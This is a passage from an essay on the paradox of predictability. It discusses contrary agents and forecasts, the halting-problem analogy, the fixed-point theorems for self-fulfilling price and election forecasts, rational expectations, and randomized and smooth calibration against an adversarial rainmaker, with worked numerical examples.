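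Suppose the computer calculates that Anna will order fish. The waiters are right to believe this as long as Anna never hears of it. If someone tells her, the forecast becomes incomplete, because it was based on her brain before she heard the news, and she may now order soup.

The computer could instead look for a forecast that would be correct if Anna believed it. Even if it finds one, MacKay's point still applies, because the forecast may be correct only if she believes it. If she rejects it and orders something else, the forecast was wrong, so she made no mistake in rejecting it. She is therefore not obliged to believe it, although onlookers who know how she will react can be certain of what she will order.

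MacKay also held that a forecast is true only if it would hold whether or not the agent heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers object that no statement about future human actions would then be true or false, including forecasts that onlookers later see come true. They are right about truth, but their objection does not refute MacKay's point about assent. That point does not apply to every choice. If Anna is allergic to everything on the menu except fish, she will order fish whatever she believes about the forecast, so she would be mistaken to doubt it.

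Takács extends MacKay's scenario to self-prediction. Peter's brain calculates his next decision, and he reads the result on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision with certainty. But a changed brain may still make the same decision, as Anna's does when she has only one safe choice. The contradiction arises only if Peter's decision changes in response to what he reads.

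### The parallel with the halting problem

The limit that Turing proved, which stops Holmes from predicting every possible Moriarty, concerns the halting problem: whether a given program will ever finish. A program that is supposed to print the final digit of pi, an example from Quanta Magazine (2025), never will. The standard proof that no program can always answer this question works much like the contrary box:

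1. Suppose there is a program H that always answers this question correctly.
2. Build a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input.
3. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

D does the opposite of what H answers, just as the box does the opposite of what is forecast. The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that this explains the whole paradox, and that Rummens and Cuypers are wrong to distinguish between predictors inside and outside the world. In Takács's account of the argument, an external predictor also needs an algorithm to compute a forecast from the initial state and the laws. If a machine inside the world can run that algorithm, it can work out the forecast without being told it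 and do the opposite. Being outside the world would then give the predictor no advantage.

Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns unlimited time. Anyone can find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. It may be impossible to find out whether the program will ever do a certain thing, but the box lights a lamp at a known time.

Syrakos's objection succeeds for the lamp at noon if the world's laws are computable. An external predictor with enough time could simulate the world step by step until noon. A box that tried to run the same simulation would have to simulate itself running it, and could not finish before noon. The box would then light a lamp for some other reason, and the external predictor would see which lamp it lit. Gijsbers's argument is stronger for open-ended questions, such as whether the box will ever light green.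 Every general algorithm fails on some such questions, wherever the predictor is.

A weaker form of the problem remains when time is limited. *Free Agency and Determinism* discusses an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who treats decision-makers as programs that answer yes or no. If they must decide within a time T, a program can predict all their decisions, but any general method of doing so must sometimes take longer than T. A forecaster who is no faster than the agent may therefore get the right answer too late. Ismael thinks computing limits are irrelevant, because even an agent that could quickly simulate its own decision could look at the result and decide otherwise.

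The same problem arises without the box. Ismael imagines asking a predictor with a display screen, "Is the answer that is about to appear on the screen 'no'?" Whether the screen shows "yes" or "no", the answer is wrong. According to Scientific American, the physicist David Wolpert proved that for any device that answers questions about the universe it belongs to, there is some yes-or-no question it cannot answer correctly. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and holds however much computing power the device has. It applies to questions about the past and the present as well as the future.

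### Does the failure need a further explanation?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that solving the paradox requires no theory of physics. They compare it to telling someone that you correctly predict they will eat eggs tomorrow, and that they will skip the eggs because you said so. That statement contradicts itself without mentioning determinism or an all-knowing predictor. They add that the paradox would also arise for a being that received information directly from the future instead of calculating it. They conclude that we need not deny that perfect predictors are possible.

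Ismael does deny it, for predictors inside the world. The argument starts from Newton's physics, in which a list of everything a predictor has observed never fixes the future by itself, because an unobserved object might also exert a force. The predictor would also need to know that the list is complete, and Ismael argues that no collection of observations can establish that.

Special relativity creates a more definite gap, because nothing travels faster than light. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth, so the first light from a solar flare at 11:51 arrives at about 11:59:20. A predictor on Earth that must announce its forecast at 11:59 cannot have seen the flare, but the flare might affect the box before noon. Whatever the predictor has learned by 11:59, influences from farther away can still arrive before the lamp lights.

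This shows that no embedded predictor can be certain of everything, but it does not explain the contrary box, which would defeat the forecast even if nothing arrived from space. Dorst makes a related objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. An embedded predictor might not know that its information was complete, but it could correctly guess that it was. The box would still defeat the resulting forecast, so the predictor's lack of knowledge cannot be why the forecast fails. Dorst also imagines a small world made of a grid of cells, with simple laws and clearly marked edges. An inhabitant could explore all of it and record the state of every cell, and the same puzzle would still arise.

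Ismael's further explanation, which fits the box better, is that the forecast is one of the causes of the colour. The predictor must therefore know what it will announce before it can calculate the colour, but once it settles on an announcement, it has a reason to change it. Rummens and Cuypers make essentially the same point with their three equations.

Dorst's own solution relies on a view of laws named after the philosopher David Hume. On this view, laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens, including what has not happened yet, whereas many philosophers think that laws make events happen. If laws are summaries, they also cover the announcement and the box's response. So if a predictor knows the past state and calculates correctly, but the box then falsifies the forecast, the supposed laws were not an accurate summary. Dorst compares this to guessing which tune a pianist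 is playing when you have to give your guess by playing a note on the same piano. If someone has rigged the notes, your guess changes the tune, so the guess is wrong.

Dorst uses a story about two colleagues to show that an explanation is desirable. Avi guesses the universe's laws and its past state. Trey plans to calculate what Avi's guess implies about a contrary box and to feed the result into the box. If Trey calculates correctly and the box works, Avi's guess must be wrong, however she revises it. It seems strange that Trey's plans could rule out a correct guess about the past. Dorst thinks the Humean view removes the mystery, because on that view the laws are not settled until the events have happened.

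The story does not show that the mistake must be Avi's. Trey's calculation has to cover Trey's own announcement, since the announcement is part of what happens. If Avi has guessed correctly, Trey cannot both finish the calculation correctly and feed the result to a working box. So the error may be in Trey's calculation, and no fact about the past has to change.

Dorst's solution also has a drawback. It works only if there are no facts yet about the future, and Dorst acknowledges that this view of time appears to conflict with some of the best physical theories. Ismael proposed the Humean solution in 2016 and later replaced it with the argument about the total state of the world.

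Dorst replies to Garrett and Joaquin that an explanation is worth having even if nobody strictly needs one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. That is reasonable, but Rummens and Cuypers already provide a much simpler explanation. The predictor's announcement has to match what the agent does, and the agent does the opposite of whatever is announced. Garrett and Joaquin are right that we don't need a deeper fact about space, time or the laws of nature to see why this fails.

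### Determinism and free will

The box is compatible with determinism in Laplace's sense, in which the past and the laws fix the future. Its crossed wires obey deterministic laws, and an external predictor could calculate everything it does. Takács, following Popper, defines "scientific determinism" as the view that science could in principle predict every event from within the world, and says that the paradox refutes it. The box does refute that view if the predictor has to reveal its forecasts.

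Scriven reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He thinks the argument disproves determinism if determinism means that someone could always infer a choice beforehand, but not if it means that exact laws govern events, so that people could explain any choice afterwards.

The box defies every forecast anyone gives it, but nobody thinks it has free will, so defying forecasts is not enough for freedom. Rummens and Cuypers argue that it is not necessary either. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour repair a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you can help freely and make the forecast come true.

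They suggest that being able to accept some forecasts and reject others matters more, and they call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control". You might reject a forecast because you learned that the forecaster wanted to manipulate you, or because it revealed an urge you would rather not act on. A deterministic brain could work this way, just as a deterministic box can reverse a word. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, likewise considers a person whose policy is to defy every forecast, and argues that determinism does not prevent anyone from carrying out that policy.

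In the later article, Ismael adds that a decision is like a forecast that cannot be wrong. If the question is "What answer is about to appear on the screen?", whatever answer appears is correct. Similarly, you cannot be wrong about what you are deciding, because deciding settles it. Ismael thinks this explains the feeling of freedom better than any limit on computing does.

Syrakos would like people to have a kind of free will that determinism rules out, but finds no support in the paradox for either its existence or the opposing view that free will and determinism are compatible. In Syrakos's account, the predictor fails because of determinism. Once it has pressed a button, the wiring determines which bulb will light.

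This is correct about the box. Take-it-or-leave-it control is a more plausible part of human freedom than contrariness alone, because it depends on a person's reasons. But a critic who thinks determinism rules out free will can accept that people have this control and still object that the past fixed which forecasts they would reject. The contrary box does not help either side answer the other.

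## Forecasts that come true after publication: the fixed-point theorem of 1954

A price or a vote share can take intermediate values, unlike the colour of the contrary box's lamp. In 1954, two papers used this difference to answer Morgenstern's pessimism about economic forecasts. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether an economist can publish a price forecast that stays correct after sellers react to it. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, asked the same about a pollster's election forecast. All three argued that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast.

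### Prices and votes

Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for a typical commodity. As Palacio-Vera explains, the price in their model depends on the price suppliers expect, and a published forecast changes that expectation. For example, farmers who expect a high price for wheat plant more, and the larger harvest brings the price down. Suppose the price in dollars is 12 minus half the price farmers expect. If they expect last year's price of 10, the price will be 7, so an economist can correctly forecast 7 in private. If the economist publishes that forecast and farmers believe it, they plant less and the price comes out at 8.50. A published forecast of 8 comes true, because 12 − 8/2 = 8.

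Simon's paper dealt with the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the side that is ahead in a pollster's forecast, and the underdog effect, in which they move towards the side that is behind. Either effect can make the forecast self-defeating.

The argument uses four assumptions:

1. A correct private forecast is possible.
2. The forecaster knows how the public will react, including how many people will believe the forecast.
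3. The outcome has fixed limits, as a share of the vote must lie between 0 and 100 per cent.
4. The outcome varies continuously with the forecast. It never jumps, so a small enough change in the forecast has as small an effect as one likes.

The limits and continuity are enough to ensure that a correct public forecast exists, but the forecaster needs the other two assumptions to find it.

### Why a correct forecast exists

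Let p be the published forecast of a share between 0 and 1, and R(p) the share that results. The proof looks at the gap between them, g(p) = R(p) − p:

1. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, so g(0) is zero or positive.
2. If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher than the forecast, so g(1) is zero or negative.
3. Since R is continuous, g is continuous too.
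4. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is at least zero at one end of an interval and at most zero at the other must equal zero somewhere in the interval. At that point R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the same argument with a pencil and a square. If you draw a line from any point on the left side to any point on the right side, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, the line has to touch the diagonal. Each point where they meet is a correct public forecast.

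The proof fails if the price has no fixed limits. If buyers always bid a dollar more than the forecast price p, then R(p) = p + 1, which is continuous but has no fixed point. If a law capped the price at 100 dollars, a forecast of 100 would come true.

Forecasters often have to predict several quantities that affect one another. For these cases, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who proved that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. A closed set includes its own boundary, a bounded set has a finite size, and a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The possible divisions of the vote among three candidates form a triangle, which meets all three conditions. The theorem can fail for a set that is not convex, such as a ring, because a quarter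 turn moves every point on it.

Suppose the farmers can also grow maize. A higher forecast for maize draws land away from wheat and so raises the price of wheat, and a higher forecast for wheat does the same for maize. If W and M are the published forecasts, let the resulting prices be:

- wheat: 10.5 − W/2 + M/4
- maize: 7 − M/2 + W/4

If the economist publishes forecasts of 8 for wheat and 6 for maize, both come true. If the economist kept the 8 but published 10 for maize, wheat would sell for 9, so an error about one crop makes the forecast for the other wrong too. As long as the reactions are continuous and keep prices within fixed limits, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct pair exists, even when the reactions are too complicated to solve by hand, but it does not identify the pair.

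### An election with underdog voters

Suppose that candidate A would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that supporters of the side forecast to lose turn out in greater numbers. If p is the forecast of A's share, let the result be

R(p) = 0.52 − 0.2(p − 0.5).

A forecast of a tie gives neither side an extra reason to vote, and A gets 52 per cent. A loses a fifth of a point for every point the forecast puts A above 50.

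If the pollster publishes 52 per cent, A gets 0.52 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.516, or 51.6 per cent. To find the correct public forecast, the pollster sets the result equal to the forecast:

p = 0.52 − 0.2(p − 0.5), so 1.2p = 0.62 and p ≈ 0.5167.

If the published forecast is about 51.67 per cent, the result will match it. With a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the minus sign before 0.2 becomes a plus, and the correct public forecast is 52.5 per cent.

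### Repeated correction can fail when a correct forecast exists

A stronger underdog effect can reverse the result. Suppose that each point above 50 in the forecast lowers A's vote share by two points, so that R(p) = 0.52 − 2(p − 0.5). Publishing 52 per cent now yields 48 per cent, and A loses. A correct forecast still exists, because setting R(p) = p gives 3p = 1.52, or p ≈ 0.5067. If the pollster publishes about 50.67 per cent, A wins with that share.

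The pollster might instead try to reach the right number by publishing 52, seeing the result, and using each result as the next forecast. The table shows what this would produce if voters reacted the same way every time.

| Round | Forecast → result, slope −0.2 | Forecast → result, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 → 51.6 | 52 → 48 |
| 2 | 51.6 → 51.68 | 48 → 56 |
| 3 | 51.68 → 51.664 | 56 → 40 |
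| 4 | 51.664 → 51.6672 | 40 → 72 |
| 5 | 51.6672 → 51.6666 | 72 → 8 |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope, so the distance shrinks to a fifth each time with a slope of −0.2 and doubles with a slope of −2. In the second case, the formula would give A more than 100 per cent after the fifth round, so the real reaction has to level off, and the forecasts would then alternate between 100 and 0 per cent for ever.

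In 1963 Buck, the philosopher who proposed the four conditions for a reflexive prediction, mistook the theorem for a claim about this kind of correction. He argued that a forecaster can reach a correct public forecast after a series of failures if the corrected forecasts converge. In their 1965 reply, Grunberg and Modigliani call this a tempting mistake. The theorem does not require the corrections to converge or the forecaster to fail first. An election happens only once, so the pollster would have to make the corrections on paper, and anyone who knows R well enough to do that can solve R(p) = p directly.

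Catching up can still be useful for repeated forecasts, such as a monthly price forecast, because the forecaster can learn from the errors without knowing R beforehand. It works better with smaller corrections. With the slope of −2, a forecaster who moves only halfway from each forecast to its result publishes 52, 50, 51, 50.5 and 50.75, approaching 50.67.

Palacio-Vera finds the same pattern when people correct their own expectations. If everyone is a hermit (someone who avoids the crowd) and corrects their whole last error, the outcome can swing back and forth for ever. The swings die down if people correct only part of the error.

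### Whole votes and mathematical proofs

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert complained in *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (1984) that social scientists use advanced mathematics to imitate the success of physics, and that many academics cite deep theorems to impress or silence their colleagues. He also criticized Simon's proof, first for using continuous variables. Votes are whole numbers, so a share of the vote cannot take every value between 0 and 1.

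The objection is correct, but it makes little difference in a large election. In an electorate of 1,000 with the slope of −0.2, a forecast of 517 votes for A yields 516.6, which rounds to 517, so the forecast is exactly right. With the slope of −2, a forecast of 506 yields 508, and a forecast of 507 yields 506. No whole-number forecast is exactly right, but a forecast of 507 is off by only one vote.

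A version of the proof for whole numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than k votes. The gap between result and forecast is at least zero for the lowest forecast and at most zero for the highest, and it changes by at most k + 1 from one forecast to the next. Where it passes zero, the sizes of the two neighbouring gaps add up to at most k + 1, so one of the two forecasts is wrong by at most (k + 1)/2 votes. In the example, k is 2 and the limit is 1.5 votes. The error can therefore be large only if a one-vote change in the forecast can change the result by many votes.

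Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone can establish facts, even facts about what is possible. His doubt is fair, because the theorem applies only if voters react continuously, and only evidence about voters can show whether they do. But Simon was answering people who thought that reactions to a forecast must make it wrong. To refute them, he needed only one consistent example in which voters react and the forecast still comes true, and mathematics can provide one.

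Aubert also thought the proof unnecessary, since everyone knows from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. But those forecasts may come from elections in which few voters cared about the polls, so they do not show that a forecast can be right when many voters react to it, which was the point in dispute. Aubert's complaint about deep theorems is stronger, because Simon did not need Brouwer's theorem for a single vote share. The intermediate value theorem is enough, and school algebra is enough if the reaction is linear.

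### Jumps and yes-or-no outcomes

Continuity matters more when people react to a threshold, because the result can then jump. Suppose that A's supporters become complacent and stay at home whenever a forecast puts A above 50 per cent, which leaves A with 48 per cent. Otherwise they turn out and A gets 52 per cent. A forecast of 48 produces 52 and a forecast of 52 produces 48. Since no other results are possible, no public forecast of A's share is correct. On the graph, the line jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

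A jump does not always rule out a correct forecast. If A gets 53 per cent whenever the forecast puts A ahead and 47 otherwise, both 53 and 47 are correct forecasts. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it can miss the diagonal only by jumping downward. Continuity is therefore sufficient for a correct forecast to exist, but not necessary.

Yes-or-no outcomes have no intermediate values. In a letter, *In short* (Barrow, 1998), the cosmologist John Barrow argues that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. He wanted to explain why Simon had apparently proved that a kind of prediction was possible when Popper and MacKay had ruled it out. The economist Steven Durlauf had earlier replied, in a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility*, that this criticism "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction.

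Barrow is right about a single choice, such as which lamp the box will light. But the objection does not hold for elections, where many separate choices add up to a vote share that can change in small steps. MacKay's argument was about one person's decision, so it did not conflict with Simon's result.

An exact percentage can help the pollster name the winner. With the slope of −2, a pollster who had to publish either 52 or 48 would name the wrong winner either way, since A loses if the forecast is 52 and wins if it is 48. A pollster who could publish 50.67 would name the right one. This works only if voters respond to the size of the lead. If they notice only which side is ahead, as the complacent supporters do, no exact percentage will help, though a forecaster may do better by choosing the forecast at random.

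Grunberg later claimed only that at least one correct public forecast exists in most cases where a forecast would defeat itself. Harel concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. The two claims are compatible. Whether a correct public forecast exists often depends on whether the reaction has a downward jump.

### More than one correct forecast

The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Suppose that a newspaper forecasts what share of depositors will withdraw their money from a bank, and that a forecast of p leads a share R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ to withdraw. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent all come true. A forecast of 40 per cent leads about 35 per cent to withdraw, while a forecast of 60 per cent leads about 65 per cent to do so. The newspaper cannot work out from R which of the three correct forecasts to publish,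 and the bank's survival depends on that choice.

Palacio-Vera describes an extreme case in which everyone is a tracker, meaning someone who follows the crowd. If trackers fully believe a public forecast, it comes true whatever number it contains. The forecaster does not need a correct private forecast, so the first of the four assumptions is unnecessary here. The forecaster may also be unable to make one, because people's expectations can shift abruptly when no forecast is announced.

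In Palacio-Vera's example of partial belief, a forecaster announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, but knows that the true share will be half of whatever share is announced. The public forecast is wrong, though the forecaster can privately predict seven sixteenths and be right. If the true share is always half of the forecast, then R(p) = p/2, and a public forecast of zero comes true, as the theorem requires. Palacio-Vera therefore goes too far, for this example, in concluding that no public forecast can be correct when trackers only partly believe it.

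### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of making private forecasts. This understates how much more a public forecast demands. To forecast the election privately, the pollster needs only one number, the 52 per cent that A would get without publication. A public forecast also requires the slope. Elections without published polls may reveal the first number, but not the slope.

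A wrong estimate of the slope can lead the pollster to forecast the wrong winner. Suppose the pollster believes the slope is −0.2 and publishes 51.67 per cent, but the true slope is −2. A then gets 48.67 per cent and loses. A forecast of 50.67 would have been correct, but the pollster had no way of knowing that. Palacio-Vera makes this criticism of the 1954 model, in which the forecaster has to know every equation in the market and how far suppliers will believe the forecast.

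*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasts that a decision-maker uses to set policy, which then changes the outcome. A forecaster who wants to minimize the average squared error and knows exactly how the decision-maker will react does best to correct for the reaction in full, which makes the forecast unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased.

The election example shows why. Suppose that the slope is equally likely to be 0 or −4, so that it averages −2. The fixed point for the average slope is 50.67 per cent. If the pollster publishes that figure, A gets either 52 or 49.33 per cent, and the forecast is wrong by 1.33 points in both cases. If the pollster publishes 50.46 per cent, A gets either 52 or 50.15 per cent. The errors are then 1.54 and 0.31 points, and the mean squared error falls from 1.78 to 1.23. The lower forecast is biased, because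 A's share will average 51.08 per cent, but voters react to it less, which makes the result less uncertain.

Repeated forecasting can make matters better or worse. In 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild extended the 1954 model to a crop market in which farmers base each year's planting on earlier prices. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that with a perfect public forecast the price could settle into equilibrium through smaller and smaller swings, but that with an imperfect one it never reached equilibrium. In Palacio-Vera's own model, if there are enough hermits and people correct part of their error after each round, the outcome settles at the same value whether or not everyone believes the forecast. A forecaster who publishes that value will eventually be right, even without knowing how many people believe it. This may help a traffic service that issues a forecast every morning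 more than a pollster who has only one election to forecast.

### When more data rules out a correct forecast

Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, extended the question to an economy in which people trade many goods under uncertainty. A forecast in this setting is statistically correct if it gets the probabilities right, even though nobody can predict the exact result. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

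A market much simpler than Jordan's shows how extra data can be a problem. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally common, and that the forecaster and the millers know which kind of year it is. Investors do not know, and they have to place their orders before the market opens. If they learn nothing, wheat sells for 11 dollars in a wet year, when millers buy more, and for 9 in a dry year. If they find out which kind of year it is, they sell in a wet year and buy in a dry one, which brings the price to 10 in both cases.

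Suppose the forecaster publishes 11 in wet years and 9 in dry years. Investors can tell from the number which kind of year it is, and the price is 10. If the forecaster publishes 10 every year, investors learn nothing, and the price is 11 or 9. Investors can tell the years apart if the two forecasts differ by even a cent. The reaction therefore jumps when the forecasts become equal, although nobody in this market is contrary and prices can take any value.

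A forecaster who did not know the weather could announce that prices of 9 and 11 are equally likely, and would be statistically correct. A forecaster who knows the weather knows that this announcement is wrong for the current year, but cannot publish anything better without changing the price. Jordan's result thus weakens the reassurance of the 1954 theorem, because in some markets a forecaster who knows more about the economy has no correct forecast to publish, even though one who knows less does.

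### Rational expectations and the Lucas critique

In the 1954 model, the forecaster can know more than the public. The economist John Muth, who worked with Modigliani and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, largely removed that difference in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). He proposed that firms' expectations are on average the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory predicted prices better than firms did, people could profit by speculating or by selling forecasts until the advantage was gone. Muth concluded that a public forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless it used inside information. In the wheat market, farmers would already expect a price of 8 dollars, so publishing that forecast would change nothing. In *Rational Expectations* (Hoover and Young, 2013), a panel discussion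 of Muth's paper, the economist Neil Wallace calls rational expectations an equilibrium concept, which is close to how Hayek had described correct foresight. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas applied the idea to forecasts of the effects of government policies. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a response function estimated from past data under one policy may not hold under another. This argument became known as the Lucas critique. For example, output may rise with inflation while inflation surprises people, but a lasting increase in inflation need not raise output once they expect it. Lucas thought economists have some hope of predicting how people will respond to a new policy if the government announces it as a clear rule, but little hope if people have to work it out from a series of unexplained decisions.

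## Probability forecasts against an agent who sees them first

The contrary box defeats any forecaster who has to name a colour. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is not wrong just because it rains, so stating a probability seems safer, but a series of such forecasts can be wrong. Forecasters are calibrated if, for each probability they use, it rains on about that percentage of the days to which they gave it. For example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance.

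Suppose a rainmaker controls the weather, hears the forecast each morning, and makes it rain exactly when the stated chance is below 50 per cent. Stating probabilities does not by itself protect a forecaster from a contrary agent like this.

### Why every deterministic forecaster fails

The usual measure of calibration is a score. For each number p that the forecaster has used, let n(p) be the number of days with that forecast and a(p) the share of those days on which it rained. After T days the score is the average gap between the two, weighted by how often the forecaster used each number:

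K = Σ (n(p)/T) × |a(p) − p|

Over 100 days, the rainmaker might produce this record:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 40 | 70 points |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | 50 points |
| 80% | 40 | 0 | 80 points |

The score is 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 70 percentage points. Other forecasts can reduce it, but never below 50. Rain always follows a forecast below 50 and never follows a forecast of 50 or more, so the gap is always at least 50 points. Learning from the record does not help, because a forecaster who notices that it always rains after a forecast of 30 can raise the forecast, but the rain stops once the forecast reaches 50.

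Keeping a forecast secret does not help a deterministic forecaster, who uses a fixed rule to derive each forecast from past forecasts and weather. Foster and Hart (2018) point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that an agent who knows the rule can compute the forecast. The statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can be calibrated against every possible sequence of weather.

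### Choosing between neighbouring forecasts at random

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, the player that chooses the outcomes. Nature can keep the observed frequencies from matching the stated probabilities if the forecaster can't randomize, but a forecaster who randomizes can bring the two as close together as they like. Nature may know the forecaster's method, the whole record and the probability of each possible forecast today, but must choose the outcome before seeing which forecast was drawn.

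The forecaster needs very little randomness. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a method that only ever chooses between two neighbouring numbers, and describes it as almost identical to the first one that Foster and Vohra devised in 1991. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, simplify it further. With forecasts in steps of ten points, their rule works like this:

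1. For each possible forecast, the forecaster records the excess, which is the number of rainy days minus the number that the forecasts implied.
2. If any forecast has an excess of zero, the forecaster uses it.
3. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive excess and the higher with a negative one. There is always such a pair, because a forecast of 0 cannot have a negative excess and a forecast of 100 cannot have a positive one.
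4. The forecaster chooses between the two at random, with odds inversely proportional to the sizes of their excesses.

Suppose it has rained on 24 of the 50 days with a forecast of 40 per cent. Those forecasts implied 20 rainy days, so the excess is 4. It has rained on 22 of the 60 days with a forecast of 50 per cent. Those forecasts implied 30 rainy days, so the excess is −8. The forecaster therefore randomly chooses a forecast of 40 per cent with probability two thirds or 50 per cent with probability one third.

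The sum of the squared excesses shows how bad the record is. Each day adds roughly twice the excess of the chosen forecast times that day's error, where the error is 1 − p if it rains and −p if it does not. The expected additions are:

- Rain: 2 × [⅔ × 4 × 0.6 + ⅓ × (−8) × 0.5] ≈ 0.53
- No rain: 2 × [⅔ × 4 × (−0.4) + ⅓ × (−8) × (−0.5)] ≈ 0.53

The two figures are equal, so a rainmaker who has not seen the draw cannot make the record worse by choosing rain or dry weather. A rainmaker who sees the draw makes it rain after 40 and keeps it dry after 50, and the expected addition is then 2 × [⅔ × 4 × 0.6 + ⅓ × 8 × 0.5] ≈ 5.87, eleven times as much.

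Smaller steps reduce the remaining error. A slightly different version of the rule limits the expected long-run score to half a step, or 5 points with ten-point steps and half a point with one-point steps. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove that the error of randomized methods after T forecasts can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and in general no faster. They also study forecasting short intervals instead of randomizing.

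Foster remarks that the randomization hides only the last digit of the forecast, but that digit must stay hidden. If the rainmaker learns whether the forecast is 49 or 50, the rainmaker will make it rain after every 49 and never after a 50. Similarly, a newspaper could safely print Holmes's odds but not the result of his draw. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster note the awkward consequence that a weather forecaster cannot easily announce such a forecast. Foster and Vohra's result therefore does not cover public forecasts.

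The method also gives no information about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting", because the forecaster chooses each forecast to offset past errors.

### Leaky forecasts and smooth calibration

Foster and Hart (2018) call public forecasts leaky and show that a deterministic forecaster can succeed with them if the score treats almost identical forecasts similarly.

In one example, a forecaster says 30.01 per cent on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99 per cent on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The gaps between the forecasts and the actual frequency of rain are about 25 and 50 points, so the ordinary score, which averages the gaps over all the days, is about 33. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30 per cent, and every forecast was within a hundredth of a point of that.

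Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather. One way is to give a day with forecast q the weight 1 − |q − p|/δ when judging forecast p, or no weight if q is more than δ away. With δ at one point, a day with a forecast half a point away counts half. The weights have to fall gradually because, if the score used bins with sharp edges, such as 35 to 45 and 45 to 55, the rainmaker could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 45. The average forecast in every bin would then differ from the frequency of rain by at least 45 points.

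Smoothing makes the original rainmaker easy to deal with. Suppose the forecaster says 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 per cent on even days, and the weather is dry on odd days and wet on even days. The ordinary score is 50.01 points. The smoothed score is about half a point when δ is one point, and about 0.05 points when δ is ten points.

That trick works only against this rainmaker. Foster and Hart prove that for any positive error and any limit on how steeply the weights may change, some deterministic procedure keeps the smoothed score within that error after enough days, whatever the agent does. The procedure only has to look back over a fixed number of recent days and choose from a finite list of possible forecasts.

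Foster and Hart give a much shorter proof in 2021. Divide each day among several groups, so that group i receives a share wᵢ(p) that varies continuously with the forecast p. The shares for each day add up to 1. Let y be 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and let Gᵢ be the running total of wᵢ(p) × (y − p) in group i. For each forecast p that the forecaster might make next, let φ(p) be the sum of wᵢ(p) × Gᵢ over all groups. This is the past error in the neighbourhood of p. The forecaster then does the following:

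1. If φ(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
2. If φ(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
3. Otherwise φ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Because it is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster publishes that number.

In all three cases φ(p) × (y − p) is zero or negative, whether it rains or not. The sum of the squared totals therefore rises by at most 1 a day, and after T days no total is larger than √T. The error in any group, averaged over all T days, is at most 1/√T, or one percentage point after 10,000 days. Seeing the forecast does not help the rainmaker, because the inequality holds either way.

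Here is how the procedure runs against the rainmaker with just two groups, a low group that receives the share 1 − p of each day and a high group that receives p. On the first day every total is zero, so any forecast satisfies the inequality, and the forecaster starts at 50 per cent instead of the 0 that step 1 would give. The three steps determine all the later forecasts:

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Low total | High total |
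|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Dry | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | Rain | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | Dry | 0.56 | −0.81 |
| 4 | 41% | Rain | 0.91 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 61% | Dry | 0.67 | −0.95 |
| 6 | 42% | Rain | 1.02 | −0.71 |

As the totals grow, each day's weather changes the next forecast less, and the forecasts approach 50% from above and below. Using more groups makes the test stricter.

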